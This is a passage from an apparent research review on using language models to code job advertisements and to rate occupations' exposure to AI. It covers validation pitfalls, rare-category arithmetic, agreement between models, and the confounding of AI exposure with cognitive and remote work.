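The table cannot show which method is best. Rony and Patman's 61%, for example, was measured on advertisements from the same website and period as the training data, and such figures usually fall on new data. Li and colleagues' sample is so small that each result has a margin of error of about nine or ten percentage points. Their human annotators matched the final labels 83% of the time on average, much more often than any system in the study, but the annotators had also helped to decide those labels.

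Eurostat's 2024 challenge was a larger test, with advertisements from around 400 websites and results from 42 teams. Scoring used the "lowest common ancestor", which depends on how many leading digits the chosen code shares with the correct one. If the correct code is 4311, then 4313 (payroll clerks) is a near miss because only the last digit is wrong, while 2411 (accountants) is wrong from the first digit. Near misses earn some credit, so the winner probably got fewer than 58% of the codes exactly right.

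Calvin Ge and two co-authors presented TNO-Auto, a coder based on a language model, in 2025. Langezaal and colleagues cite its "accuracy" as 58% on 36,000 advertisements. Ge and both co-authors were on the team that won Eurostat's challenge with a score of 0.58, so the 58% is probably the challenge score, even though the challenge had 26,000 advertisements. It should not be compared with OPERAG's 42.6% exact matches.

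Tym and Żerebecki also gave the challenge's task to people without expert training, who scored 0.58, the same as the winning system. Their own small model, trained on official occupation descriptions without any coded advertisements, scored 0.52. The correct code was among its five best guesses 80% of the time, so a model like this may be more useful for suggesting codes to a person than for coding advertisements on its own.

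The highest figure in the table, 81%, has the weakest reference labels. Achananuparp and Lim had no human codes for their 11,920 résumé entries, so they used GPT-4o to pick the best code from those the tested systems had proposed. If every system missed the right code, GPT-4o could reject all the proposed codes but could not supply the right one. The researchers compared its choices with one person's on 100 entries and reported an 82% correlation. The 81% therefore mostly measures agreement between language models, which may make the same mistakes.

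In a related study, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Career Mobility Analysis* (Achananuparp, Xu and colleagues, 2025), online workers evaluated codes for more than 10,000 résumé job titles. The codes supplied by Lightcast, a large labour market data company, were 63% accurate. Codes from FewSOC, a system that shows a language model a few examples and has it code many titles at once, were significantly more accurate. GPT-4o's choices in the earlier study had also put Lightcast's accuracy at 63%, which is some evidence that GPT-4o's overall estimates were reasonable.

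Job advertisements contain more text than résumés, so the accuracy of Lightcast's codes may differ between the two. Beręsewicz and colleagues call Lightcast the largest global provider of statistics on online job advertisements, and note that it publishes neither its classification models nor their error rates. Researchers who use its occupation codes would have to measure the errors themselves.

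Accuracy figures can also be high because a test leaves out difficult cases. An earlier British system, by Turrell and co-authors, is often credited with 91% accuracy at three digits. That figure is its rate of agreement with the UK statistics office's software, measured only on the 34% of advertisements that the software could code with confidence. This excluded most of the advertisements with unclear titles.

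### Finding AI skills and exposed tasks

Analysts can also use language models to flag advertisements that ask for AI skills, which is a sign of adoption, or that describe tasks AI could do or speed up, which is a sign of exposure.

A search for the word "AI" would flag the "Finance Hero" advertisement because the company's slogan contains it. A language model can recognise that the slogan describes the company and not the job, but it needs a clear definition for less obvious cases. For example, "comfortable with ChatGPT" and "able to train neural networks" both refer to AI, but only the second describes a specialist.

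*Beyond Job Titles* (2026), a study of advertisements for early-career jobs, required the model to quote the advertisement exactly before marking a characteristic as present. A program can check that the quotation appears in the advertisement, which rules out invented evidence. The model can still misread what it quotes. For example, it might cite "AI-powered payroll company" as evidence that a job involves AI, when the phrase describes only the employer. The rule also does not help when the model fails to flag an advertisement that it should have flagged.

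An analyst can find exposed tasks by linking the sentences in an advertisement to O*NET. *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (2025) describes TaskMatch, a system that does this for US advertisements. A small language model picks out the sentences that describe tasks, and a second program matches each one to O*NET task statements with a similar meaning. The analyst could then look up exposure scores for those tasks instead of using the average for the whole occupation. "Finance Hero" would get separate scores for recording invoices and welcoming visitors, whichever occupation code it received, but tasks that the employer did not mention would get no score.

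The first step of TaskMatch, which identifies sentences that describe tasks, had an F1 score of 99.44 out of 100 on held-out examples. F1 combines the share of flagged sentences that describe tasks with the share of task sentences that the model finds. This score does not measure how well the second step matches each sentence to the right O*NET task, which is harder than recognising a task sentence. The researchers also had a language model judge a random sample of results. Human labels would be a stronger test, because a judging model may misread the same phrases as the system it is checking.

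Matching also requires a cut-off. *Using digital traces to analyze software work* linked each work activity to the most similar skill, but only if the similarity score was above 0.3. Raising the cut-off removes wrong matches but also some correct ones, so the number of "AI tasks" in the data depends partly on where the researcher sets it.

### The arithmetic of a rare category

Even an accurate model can give a misleading count when few advertisements belong to the category. Two error rates matter here. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone. The measured share is then

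sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share).

Suppose a model with 95% sensitivity and 97% specificity classifies 10,000 advertisements in each of two years, and the share that truly ask for AI skills doubles from 2% to 4%.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements that ask for AI skills | 200 | 400 |
| Correct flags | 190 | 380 |
| False flags | 294 | 288 |
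| All flags | 484 | 668 |
| Measured share | 4.8% | 6.7% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 39% | 57% |

The measured share in the first year is more than twice the true one, because the 3% of ads without AI skills that the model wrongly flags outnumber the 95% of ads with AI skills that it correctly flags. The true share then doubles from 2% to 4%, but the measured share rises by only 38%. The measured increase in percentage points is nearly right, at 1.8 instead of 2, so reporting the change in points is much more accurate than reporting percentage growth.

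These figures assume that the error rates stay the same, but they may change. If more companies start describing themselves as "AI-powered", the model may wrongly flag more advertisements. A fall in specificity from 97% to 96% would raise the measured share from 4.8% to 5.8% even if the true share stayed at 2%. That one-point rise is more than half the increase in the table.

Overall accuracy is misleading when few advertisements ask for AI skills. The model classifies about 97% of the first year's advertisements correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would score 98%. A small random sample is also inadequate for validation. If people label 500 advertisements at random, only about ten will ask for AI skills, which is too few for a good estimate of sensitivity. They need to label extra advertisements that the model flagged, and enough unflagged ones to find the cases it missed.

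### Limits of the advertisements themselves

Perfect labels would still describe only the advertisements in the data. The number of advertisements can differ from the number of vacancies, because one advertisement may cover ten posts and some firms fill posts without advertising. It can also differ from the number of hires, because an employer may find nobody or change its plans.

Vacancies are hard to count even before the advertisements are classified, because employers post the same job on several websites or repost it after a few weeks. Beręsewicz and colleagues drew one of their samples from over 543,000 advertisements on a large Polish service, of which about 227,000 had unique descriptions. Some of the repeats may have been for separate vacancies, such as the same job in several shops, so deleting every repeated text could undercount vacancies. Eurostat considered the problem hard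 enough to run a separate competition on it, *The Web Intelligence - Deduplication Challenge*.

Coverage also varies by source. In Poland, public employment offices receive more of the low-paid, public-sector and subsidised jobs, while better-paid jobs more often appear on job boards or go through private agencies. An AI exposure indicator would therefore cover a different mix of work depending on which source it used. *A Hybrid Semantic Normalization Framework for Mapping Multilingual Job Postings* (Zervas, Tzimas and colleagues, 2026) also describes advertisements as difficult to compare across platforms, countries and languages.

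A change in a database's sources can create a false trend. Suppose that 30% of the 100,000 advertisements in a database are for occupations highly exposed to AI. The provider then adds a job site for professionals with 20,000 advertisements, 80% of them for such occupations. The share in the database rises to about 38%, although no employer has changed its hiring.

A new classifier can have the same effect. Eurostat (2023) described its advertisement data as experimental and listed several kinds of algorithm that classified them. According to *Delivering evidence from online job advertisements* (Párraga Pérez, 2025), Eurostat and Cedefop, the EU agency for vocational training, have since added data from a language model to improve the classification of occupations and skills. Even better codes can break a time series if the older advertisements keep their old ones. Running both systems on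 the same advertisements would show how much of a change comes from the new classifier.

The wording of advertisements also changes, and employers can now use language models to write them, so the codes could change even if the jobs stay the same. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 write 1,000 advertisements for known occupations, and the coding systems generally did better on these than on the 100 real ones. That may be because GPT-4 started from a single official occupation, whereas a real job may combine several, such as doing the accounts and welcoming visitors. If AI-written advertisements use more standard language, they could be easier to code. But they could also include typical duties that the employer does not want done, and a model that flags tasks exposed to AI would count those too.

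## How far language models agree when they rate tasks

Exposure ratings lack reference labels, so researchers mostly check them by having several raters score the same tasks. These checks measure reliability, so they detect only some kinds of error.

### What repeated rating can reveal

Henseke and colleagues treat each rating as the sum of four parts:

rating = true exposure + shared bias + the rater's systematic deviation + noise.

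For any one task and a rater r, they write this as

G(r) = G* + b + δ(r) + u(r).

Here G* is the task's true exposure, and b is an error that every rater makes on that task. The systematic deviation δ(r) is a tendency of rater r that other models from the same company or generation may share. The remainder, u(r), is specific to that rater and task, and includes random variation between runs.

Suppose the true exposure of one paralegal task, summarising old cases, is 0.40 and all language models overrate it by 0.10. In addition to this shared bias, model A tends to rate such tasks 0.12 too high and model B 0.08 too low. In one run, chance adds 0.03 to A's rating and subtracts 0.01 from B's, so A gives 0.65 and B gives 0.41. Averaging many runs of A would remove the chance error and leave 0.62. Averaging A and B with many other models could also cancel their individual tendencies, leaving 0.50.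 More ratings would not correct the remaining 0.10 error, because the models would give the same ratings if the true exposure were 0.50 and they had no shared bias. Shared bias is therefore a problem of validity, which the next section covers.

### One rubric, several models

Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 rate the same O*NET tasks using the rubric that Eloundou and colleagues had used with GPT-4. The models agreed on only 57 to 73% of the task labels, and their mean exposure scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.51, as Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) report in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* In Eloundou and colleagues' study, GPT-4 and the human annotators had agreed on 66% of 2,087 work activities. Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*,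 cite a Cohen's kappa of 0.36 between Gemini and Claude, which is about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

The lowest-scoring model's mean was 0.14 and the highest-scoring model's was 0.51. Two models' scores for a task can differ by at most 1, so if all tasks count equally, these two must have labelled at least 37% of tasks differently. No two models disagreed on more than 43% of tasks, so when these two disagreed, the model with the higher mean must usually have given the higher score.

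The extra exposure could still change the order of occupations, since it may fall on some jobs and not on others. According to *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an article from Yin's own institution, Northwestern University, the models' rankings "barely correlate with each other".

Other accounts describe the range from 14% to 51% differently. Yin calls it the share of occupations with "high direct exposure" in an opinion article for IZA World of Labor, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026). The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* gives nearly the same range as the share of at-risk jobs. Northwestern University describes it as the share of the average job's tasks that AI could affect. This fits the working paper best, because the paper's abstract reports a 3.6-fold divergence in mean exposure, and 0.51 is 3.6 times 0.14. The share of "high risk" occupations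 is a separate result that varies even more between models, from 3% to 51%. A reader who confuses the two could conclude that the lowest estimate of the share of high-risk occupations is 14% rather than 3%.

The models disagree most about white-collar jobs. Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower. The Financial Times reports that economists were 10% exposed on GPT-4's original labels, just over 50% on GPT-5's and 80% on Claude's. Claude also gave high scores to many kinds of managers, from chief executives to factory supervisors, while Gemini gave them very low scores. The newspaper says the two models differ because they interpret the question differently. For instance, a rater has to decide whether drafting instructions for a team counts as supervising it.

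GPT-5's scores were on average about twice GPT-4's. Yin attributes this partly to newer models having information about abilities that AI lacked when GPT-4 was trained. The higher scores are not necessarily more accurate, however. Ledingham and colleagues note that Yin and her co-authors used the old rubric word for word, and that rubric describes a model with fixed limits, such as a memory of about 2,000 words. A rater who followed it exactly would give the same answer in 2026 as in 2023. Newer models also do not always give higher scores. Gemini 2.5 is newer than GPT-4 but gave the lowest scores of the four models.

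### Where the variation comes from

Yin and her co-authors changed only the model. Henseke and colleagues also varied the other choices a researcher makes. They combined the 44 activities in the British survey with 25 broad occupational groups, because an activity such as problem-solving involves different work for a programmer than for a plumber. This gave 1,100 pairs of activity and occupation, which they call cells.

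Nine models rated every cell: three versions of Google's Gemini, five of OpenAI's GPT and one of GLM, a Chinese model. Each model divided 100% probability among the four classes, E0 to E3, instead of choosing one. If a model gives a cell 50% for E1, 30% for E2 and 20% for E0, the score is 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.30, or 0.65. The researchers ran two of the models five times each and the other seven once each.

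The table shows how reliable the ratings were when only one thing changed. The measure is an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between cells rather than between raters. This version ignores any constant difference between raters, so a value of 1 means that their ratings differ at most by a constant.

| What changed | Ratings compared | Reliability of one rating | Reliability of their average |
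|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Random seed, GPT-4o | 5 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Prompt wording, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Model version, OpenAI | 5 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Model version, Google | 3 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Company | 3 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

The random seed, which determines the chance element in a model's answers, mattered least. Switching that element off in GPT-4o made almost no difference. A researcher who runs one model five times and gets nearly identical scores has therefore tested only the smallest of these sources of error. Other prompts may also give less stable scores. When Skills England, a government agency, used language models to help build the UK Standard Skills Classification, it got significantly different scores from repeated runs of the same prompts and changed its scoring procedure as a result.

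Versions of Google's model differed from one another as much as models from different companies did. A panel with one current model from each company would miss this variation between versions. The result for prompt wording comes from a single model, and others may be more or less sensitive to wording.

Across all nine models, about 75% of the variation came from differences between cells and 25% from the raters. Averaging k raters divides the raters' part by k, so the reliability of the average is

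0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 / k).

With nine raters this is 0.96. Three would already give 0.90, so the first few added models bring most of the gain.

Of the variation due to raters, only 11% came from differences between companies and 17% from differences between versions. The other 72% was specific to a model and a cell, as when one model gives an unusually high score to one activity in one occupation. Averaging works well here because most of the disagreement has no common direction. But the 75% of variation attributed to differences between cells includes any shared bias, because such a bias varies by task and not by rater. A reliability of 0.96 means that a similar panel would order the cells in nearly the same way, whether or not that order is correct.

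### Why order is steadier than level

The nine models ranked jobs fairly similarly, with pairwise rank correlations from 0.74 to 0.92 and a median of 0.81. They agreed much less on the level of exposure. Mean exposure ranged from 0.29 to 0.46, and the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%.

An example shows how a modest difference in level can have such a large effect. Suppose a country has ten occupations of equal size. Rater A scores them 0.36, 0.40, 0.43, 0.45, 0.47, 0.48, 0.49, 0.51, 0.53 and 0.56. Rater B scores each occupation 0.04 higher than A does, and rater C scores each 0.07 lower than A does.

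| | Rater C | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Workers in occupations above 0.5 | 0% | 30% | 60% |
| Rank correlation with rater A | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two sets of scores rank the occupations in the same order and their means differ by 0.11, yet the share of highly exposed workers goes from none to more than half. Many of the scores lie close to the 0.5 threshold, so a small shift moves several occupations across it. Real job scores often cluster like this because each is an average over many tasks, and few jobs consist entirely of exposed or entirely of unexposed tasks.

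Deviations that affect only some occupations change the order, but usually not by much. If a fourth rater agrees with A on everything except the sixth occupation, and gives it 0.50 instead of 0.48, that occupation swaps places with the seventh. Each of the two is then one place from its position in A's ranking, and the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 2 / (10 × 99), or 0.99.

In the British results, all nine models ranked physical strength and physical stamina last among the 44 activities. Rankings vary more near the top, where scores are close together. Research and development managers come first in the average ranking of 78 occupations, but individual models put them anywhere from 1st to 11th, and media professionals anywhere from 1st to 15th. Small samples add to this variation, since the survey included only 18 research and development managers. The ratings support the claim that media professionals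 are among the more exposed workers, but not that they rank third.

Changing the rubric's time threshold had a similar effect. When Henseke and colleagues required AI to save half the time instead of a quarter, the share of jobs above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%, but the new ranking of workers correlated at 0.91 with the old one. For this reason, they use only ranks in their own analyses.

Mouchel and colleagues found much the same in US data with seven freely downloadable models. The models' mean scores ran from 0.205 to 0.369, and six of the seven were between 0.288 and 0.369. In a second experiment, the researchers compared ratings made with and without extra context (news and research passages, facts about working conditions, and instructions to break each task into parts). The context lowered the average score from 0.465 to 0.311 and the number of US workers in occupations scoring above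 0.5 from 69.0 million to 39.0 million. The ranking matched records of actual AI use about equally well with or without the context.

The ranking of occupations is less stable when a change affects what counts as exposure. Mouchel and colleagues also adjusted their seven models' ratings to data on the use of Claude, and compared the resulting index with GPT-4's labels from 2023. The rank correlation across occupations was 0.92 with an integration weight of 0.5 or more, but 0.54 with a weight of 0, which gives no credit for tasks that need additional software. The correlation fell mainly because GPT-4 had put 41.4% of tasks in the classes that depend on additional software or images, while the newer models, when given the context, put only 12 to 24% there.

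Scores for a few occupations can also change greatly even when the correlation over hundreds of occupations is high. Between the same two indices, at a weight of 0.5, paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21. An economist comparing broad groups of occupations may find nearly the same results with either index, but a college deciding whether to expand its course for court reporters would reach opposite conclusions depending on which one it used.

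### Why some studies find more agreement

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found much closer agreement than Yin and her co-authors did. They asked how feasible it would be to train AI to do each task by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many times and receives a reward for good results. Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 rated the O*NET tasks in two steps:

1. The model decides whether the task requires substantial physical work. If it does, the task scores 0.
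2. The model rates every other task from 1 to 10 on eight points, such as how easily a computer could check the result and whether a simulation could stand in for the real setting. The average of the eight ratings becomes a score from 0 to 100.

Task scores from different models correlated at 0.87 to 0.90, and Gemini's occupation scores correlated at 0.97 with those of each of the other two models. The levels still differed somewhat, with GLM-5.3 giving occupations a mean score of 33.1, compared with about 29 for the others.

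The physical tasks may account for much of this agreement. They make up about 44% of the total, and any two models made the same decision in the first step for 94 to 95% of tasks. Suppose two models agree perfectly about which tasks score 0, and their scores for the rest average 50, with a standard deviation of 15. Even if those other scores were unrelated between the two models, the correlation over all tasks would be 0.83, or 0.73 with a standard deviation of 20. The models could therefore reach a high correlation largely by agreeing that AI software cannot do physical tasks such as laying bricks, while agreeing much less about the work of accountants and lawyers.

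The researchers found evidence of this effect when they compared their index with GPT-4's exposure scores from 2023. The correlation was 0.91 across all tasks, but only 0.38 when they left out the physical ones. The two indices are based on different questions, so the drop does not measure how much models disagree about office work. But it shows that a correlation across all occupations can hide disagreement about the jobs that matter most in this debate.

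The UK Civil Service offers a harder test, because much of its work is done at a desk. Ledingham and colleagues extracted 2.7 million tasks from its job advertisements, and eight models estimated how much of each task current AI could do. The models agreed moderately on the scores themselves, with a mean weighted kappa of 0.69 (a measure that penalises large differences more than small ones). Rank correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.87.

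Many of the tasks with the widest disagreement were administrative and clerical. About half of the models gave these tasks scores near zero, and the other half gave them high scores. The models' written reasons differed on whether the task needed a person to be present. An average summarizes such scores poorly. If four models give a court clerk's task 0.1 and four give it 0.8, the average is 0.45, which is far from every model's score.

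Fifteen reviewers who specialise in AI tools for the Civil Service agreed even less than the models when they scored 71 of the tasks using the same rubric. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance among any number of raters, was 0.36, compared with 0.67 for the eight models on the full set of tasks. The models may be more consistent because they apply the rubric more evenly, or because their training texts contained similar opinions about AI.

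**Averaging to occupations.** The figures in the reinforcement-learning study may be high partly because an occupation's score is an average over about 20 tasks. Random errors in individual tasks partly cancel out, which helps to explain the rise from about 0.88 for tasks to 0.97 for occupations. But averaging does not always raise agreement. In the Civil Service study, the mean rank correlation for tasks was 0.76, while the scores that two current models gave to whole roles had a correlation of only 0.68. These figures use different sets of models, so the comparison is rough. A likely reason for the lower figure is that civil servants' roles differ less from one another than occupations such as bricklaying and accountancy do. In that study, 65% of the variation in exposure was between tasks within the same role, and averaging removes that variation along with the errors.

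A more specific rubric leaves less room for interpretation. Ledingham and colleagues tested this by removing parts of an early version of their prompt and having Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate 5,623 tasks each time. Removing the numeric bands that explained what each range of scores meant shifted the scores 27 times as far as rerunning the full prompt did. Removing the instruction to reason before scoring shifted them 12 times as far. Other changes, such as adding a persona, had almost no effect. Without clear definitions of the scores, different models would presumably use different scales.

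The form of the answer also affects the ratings. Henseke and colleagues had one of their models use the original rubric from *GPTs are GPTs*, which requires a single class for each task. Agreement between these ratings and the same model's probability ratings was only 0.57, lower than between any two of the nine models. The rubric also produced a mean score of 0.54, higher than any of the nine models' means. Part of the disagreement that Yin and her co-authors found may therefore come from a rubric that forces a choice when a task falls between classes.

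Agreement can depend on which models are included. Claude gave the highest scores in Yin and her co-authors' study, and leaving out Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised alpha from 0.67 to 0.72 in the Civil Service study. Neither Henseke and colleagues nor Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink used a Claude model, so their results may show slightly more agreement than a wider selection of models would have.

The age of the models had a larger effect. Ledingham and colleagues had older versions of two of their models, Meta's Llama and Amazon's Nova, rescore the tasks from 10,000 advertisements. The older versions gave scores about 0.1 lower on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also ranked the roles differently. The old and new scores had a correlation of 0.54 for Llama and 0.36 for Nova, compared with 0.68 between current models from two different companies. Since the rubric covers current AI, some of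 the change may reflect real progress. But progress that raised every role's exposure equally would leave the correlation at 1, so the newer versions must also differ from the older ones in which roles they rate as more exposed.

The three models in the reinforcement-learning study were all recent, and recent models may agree more than older ones. The published results cannot confirm this, because that study and Yin's differ in their models, rubrics and scoring. Running the same models on the same office tasks with both rubrics would separate these explanations.

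## Whether exposure scores measure exposure to AI

Consistent exposure scores can still be wrong. For its 2023 exposure index, the ILO had GPT-4 score how far generative AI could automate the tasks in ISCO-08, and researchers checked that the scores were consistent and stable over time. Some clerical tasks, such as taking meeting notes and scheduling appointments, scored as high as 0.9. *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025) later judged these scores too optimistic, because two years of experience with the tools showed that many of the tasks still required substantial human effort.

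More runs of GPT-4 would probably have repeated the mistake. Researchers need evidence from outside the ratings to detect an error that raters share. They can ask people who know the work, compare the scores with other characteristics of jobs, look at who uses AI, and check whether the task list covers the whole job.

### Agreement with human raters

In the study by Eloundou and colleagues that introduced the standard rubric, GPT-4 and human annotators gave the same label to about 66% of work activities. But the researchers had reworded GPT-4's prompt to bring its labels closer to a set of human ones, so part of the agreement comes from that rewording. GPT-4's labels under two versions of the rubric matched 76% of the time.

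Chance alone would produce much of the 66% agreement. People put roughly 53% of tasks in E0 (no exposure), 15% in E1 (direct exposure) and 32% in the classes that need further software or images. GPT-4's shares were 44%, 14% and 42%. Two raters who chose at random in these proportions would agree about 39% of the time, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.44.

The result is weaker for direct exposure (E1) alone. People and GPT-4 agreed on whether a task belonged in E1 81% of the time, but chance would produce 75% agreement, so kappa is only about 0.23. Both put about one task in seven in E1, but the published averages imply that GPT-4 chose E1 for only about a third of the tasks that people had put there.

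The human labels are also a weak standard. The authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI, and their annotators knew language models better than the jobs, and they often rated an activity without seeing the occupation. For example, the activity "execute sales or other financial transactions" covers casino cashiers, who cash cheques in person, and online merchants, who do everything on a computer, so a single label is unlikely to be right for both.

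Eloundou and colleagues also noticed that human raters and the model tended to have trouble with three kinds of task. Some tasks, such as negotiations, would require several people to change their habits before AI could help. Others, such as counselling, are subject to rules or norms that call for human judgement or empathy. Existing software could already do the third kind, such as making reservations. These tasks are hard to rate because it is unclear what should count as exposure, so a rater who knew more about AI would still have trouble with them.

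### The ILO's survey of workers

People who do the work might be better judges. Gmyrek and colleagues first had three language models score all 29,753 tasks in Poland's occupational classification, but the scores differed so much that the researchers could not tell which model to follow. They then built the ILO's 2025 index in four steps:

1. They surveyed 1,640 employed people in Poland. Each rated 35 tasks from their own broad occupational group on a scale from 0 (no potential for automation) to 100 (full potential). The researchers dropped 105 people who had mostly answered "don't know", which left 52,558 ratings of 2,861 tasks, or about 18 per task.
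2. Labour market specialists from the ILO, the Polish research institute NASK and Poland's labour ministry reviewed 608 of the tasks. They saw the average survey score and could keep it or change it.
3. GPT-4o and Gemini received both scores for each of the 608 tasks and proposed a final one, with reasons. The researchers averaged the two proposals. The models then adjusted the other 2,253 tasks by comparing them with similar ones that the specialists had reviewed.
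4. A language model used the adjusted scores as examples to rate the 3,265 tasks in ISCO-08. The researchers checked 364 tasks whose scores had changed by more than a quarter since 2023, and discussed the 64 on which they still disagreed.

Workers and specialists often gave very different scores, especially for manual work. On a scale from 0 to 1, workers gave welding an average of 0.43, while the specialists gave it 0.05, which became the final score. For drawing up a household budget, the specialists raised the workers' 0.37 to 0.64, and the models' final score again matched the specialists' score. For keeping records of children's classes, the models' final score was 0.30, between the workers' 0.16 and the specialists' 0.43.

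The workers were less familiar with the tasks than the design suggests. For 91.5% of the tasks, respondents did not report doing anything similar in their own job, because the groups were so broad that an accountant could have rated a surgeon's task. Half of the respondents had never used generative AI. Frequent users gave higher scores, which could reflect better knowledge or more enthusiasm. The researchers could not tell which, so they weighted all respondents equally.

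Language models settled the disputes and produced the final ratings in the ILO index, so it is not an independent human check on them. The two models' proposals had a correlation of 0.96, but both models started from the same pair of human scores, so they had little room to differ. The ILO also rates tasks by how far AI could carry them out without a person, whereas *GPTs are GPTs* rates them by whether AI could halve the time they take. A difference between the two indices therefore does not show that either is wrong.

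### AI exposure or office work in general?

A score can be consistent, and even agree with human judgement, while measuring something broader than AI exposure. *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* (Rai, 2026) argues that two of the most cited scores, GPT-4's labels from 2023 and Felten and colleagues' index based on the abilities that jobs require, mostly measure how much cognitive work a job involves.

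Across 773 occupations, Felten's index had a correlation of 0.85 with a measure of cognitive ability and −0.91 with a measure of manual ability. For GPT-4's labels, the correlations were 0.70 and −0.83. Felten's index covers ten or more AI applications, but a single factor explains about 88% of the variation among them. Jobs with higher scores on either index tend to pay more, but among jobs with similar cognitive demands, higher scores go with lower pay.

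The correlation of 0.70 between GPT-4's exposure scores and cognitive ability is a serious problem for a study that attributes a change in pay to AI, because anything else that affected cognitive work would show up in the same occupations. But it does not prove that the scores are invalid. Language models work mainly with text and code, so a good measure of exposure should be higher for cognitive jobs. Cognitive ability also accounts for only about half of the variation in GPT-4's scores (0.70² = 0.49). The rest could be information about AI or error.

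Michael Webb's patent-based score is only weakly correlated with cognitive ability (0.13) and is almost unrelated to the other two scores. The low correlations do not make it better, since it may measure a different kind of AI, and Rai notes that its validity is untested.

A more useful test is whether a score can separate jobs with similar cognitive demands, such as a translator's and a psychotherapist's. Henseke and colleagues came close to this by comparing British workers within the same major occupational group. Workers whose exposure scores were higher by one interquartile range (the difference between the scores a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the ranking) were 22.6 percentage points more likely to report using AI software, but showed no clear difference in their use of automated machinery. The 22.6-point difference fell to 14.9 points after accounting for workers' use of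 automated machinery and two other kinds of workplace software. About a third of the association thus reflects digital work in general, and the rest may be specific to AI.

**Remote work.** Jobs that people can do from home are often the same ones that AI could speed up. *The broken ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examines whether this overlap could explain the decline in junior hiring, using 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the US, UK, Canada and Australia. Fortune (2026) reports that the junior share of new hires fell about 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in all four countries.

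When Lambert and Schindler analysed AI exposure and scope for remote work separately, an increase of two standard deviations in either predicted a drop of around 5 points in the junior share by 2025. When they included both in the same analysis, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

A study can mistake the effect of remote work for an effect of AI because the same occupations tend to be exposed to both. Henseke and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between AI exposure and remote work across British occupations. Suppose that only remote work reduces the junior share, by 5 points for each standard deviation. A study that looked only at AI exposure would still find a fall of about 4.1 points (0.82 × 5) for each standard deviation of AI exposure. If AI were the only cause, a study that looked only at remote work would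 wrongly attribute a fall to remote work. Including both factors avoids these errors, but the overlap makes each estimate less precise, with a standard error about 1.75 times as large as it would be if the two were unrelated.

Controlling for remote work may also remove some of AI's real effect. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that the pandemic split junior office jobs into separate, machine-readable tasks. If so, remote work helped expose these jobs to AI, and an analysis that holds it constant removes part of the effect it is trying to measure. If researchers measure AI exposure less accurately than remote work, an analysis that includes both will also tend to attribute some of AI's effect to remote work.

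The decline in early-career hiring began in early 2022, several months before the release of ChatGPT, so the timing favours remote work as the explanation for its start. The timing is weaker evidence about later years, when AI could have added to the decline. Better exposure scores cannot fully separate the effects of AI and remote work, because two jobs with the same score may differ in how much their employers use AI. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* calls for detailed data on workplace adoption to distinguish them.

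### Predicting who uses AI

If exposure scores measure exposure to AI, workers in high-scoring jobs should be more likely to use it. Henseke and colleagues tested this with the 2023–24 British survey, and their index predicted reported use with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.72.

The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI user has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-user. Suppose three users have scores of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, and three non-users have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The user has the higher score in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The index has an AUC of 0.72, so it puts a user and a non-user in the wrong order 28% of the time. Henseke and colleagues treat 0.70 as a practical minimum for a useful prediction.

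Like a rank correlation, the AUC depends only on order, so it provides no evidence about how many jobs are highly exposed.

The survey also shows that AI use grew mainly in the more exposed jobs. Between late 2023 and the first half of 2024, the predicted share of workers using AI rose from 31% to 47% in the most exposed fifth of jobs. In the least exposed fifth, it went from 9% to 7%, which is not a clear change.

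These results depend on workers' own reports, and workers may have heard the same claims about AI that language models absorbed in training. For example, workers may be more likely to call software AI if it helps with problem-solving than if it corrects grammar, because people often discuss AI in the context of problem-solving. If the models also overrate problem-solving's exposure to AI for this reason, the scores will appear to predict AI use better than they do.

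Suppose two occupations each have 1,000 workers, 300 of whom use AI. The first is often in the news as a job that AI is changing, so 80% of its AI users recognise their software as AI, compared with 50% in the second. A survey would find that 24% of workers use AI in the first occupation and 15% in the second. Models trained on the same news would give the first a higher score, so the scores would appear to predict a difference in AI use that does not exist.

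In the notation of the previous section, this happens when the shared bias b is related to errors in workers' reports. A panel of models cannot detect it, so Henseke and colleagues looked for indirect evidence:

- They added nine existing exposure measures to the analysis, including some based on human ratings. If the new index only repeated common beliefs about AI, the older measures should have absorbed most of its predictive power. The effect fell from 22.6 to 15.4 points, so about two-thirds of it remained.
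- They compared their index with both versions of the scores from *GPTs are GPTs*. The rank correlation was 0.76 with the human version and 0.75 with GPT-4's, so the index was no closer to the ratings made by a language model.
- They tested a survey question about software that simplifies complex mental tasks, which does not mention AI. The index predicted this too, with an effect of 17.8 points, although the question may cover a different set of products.
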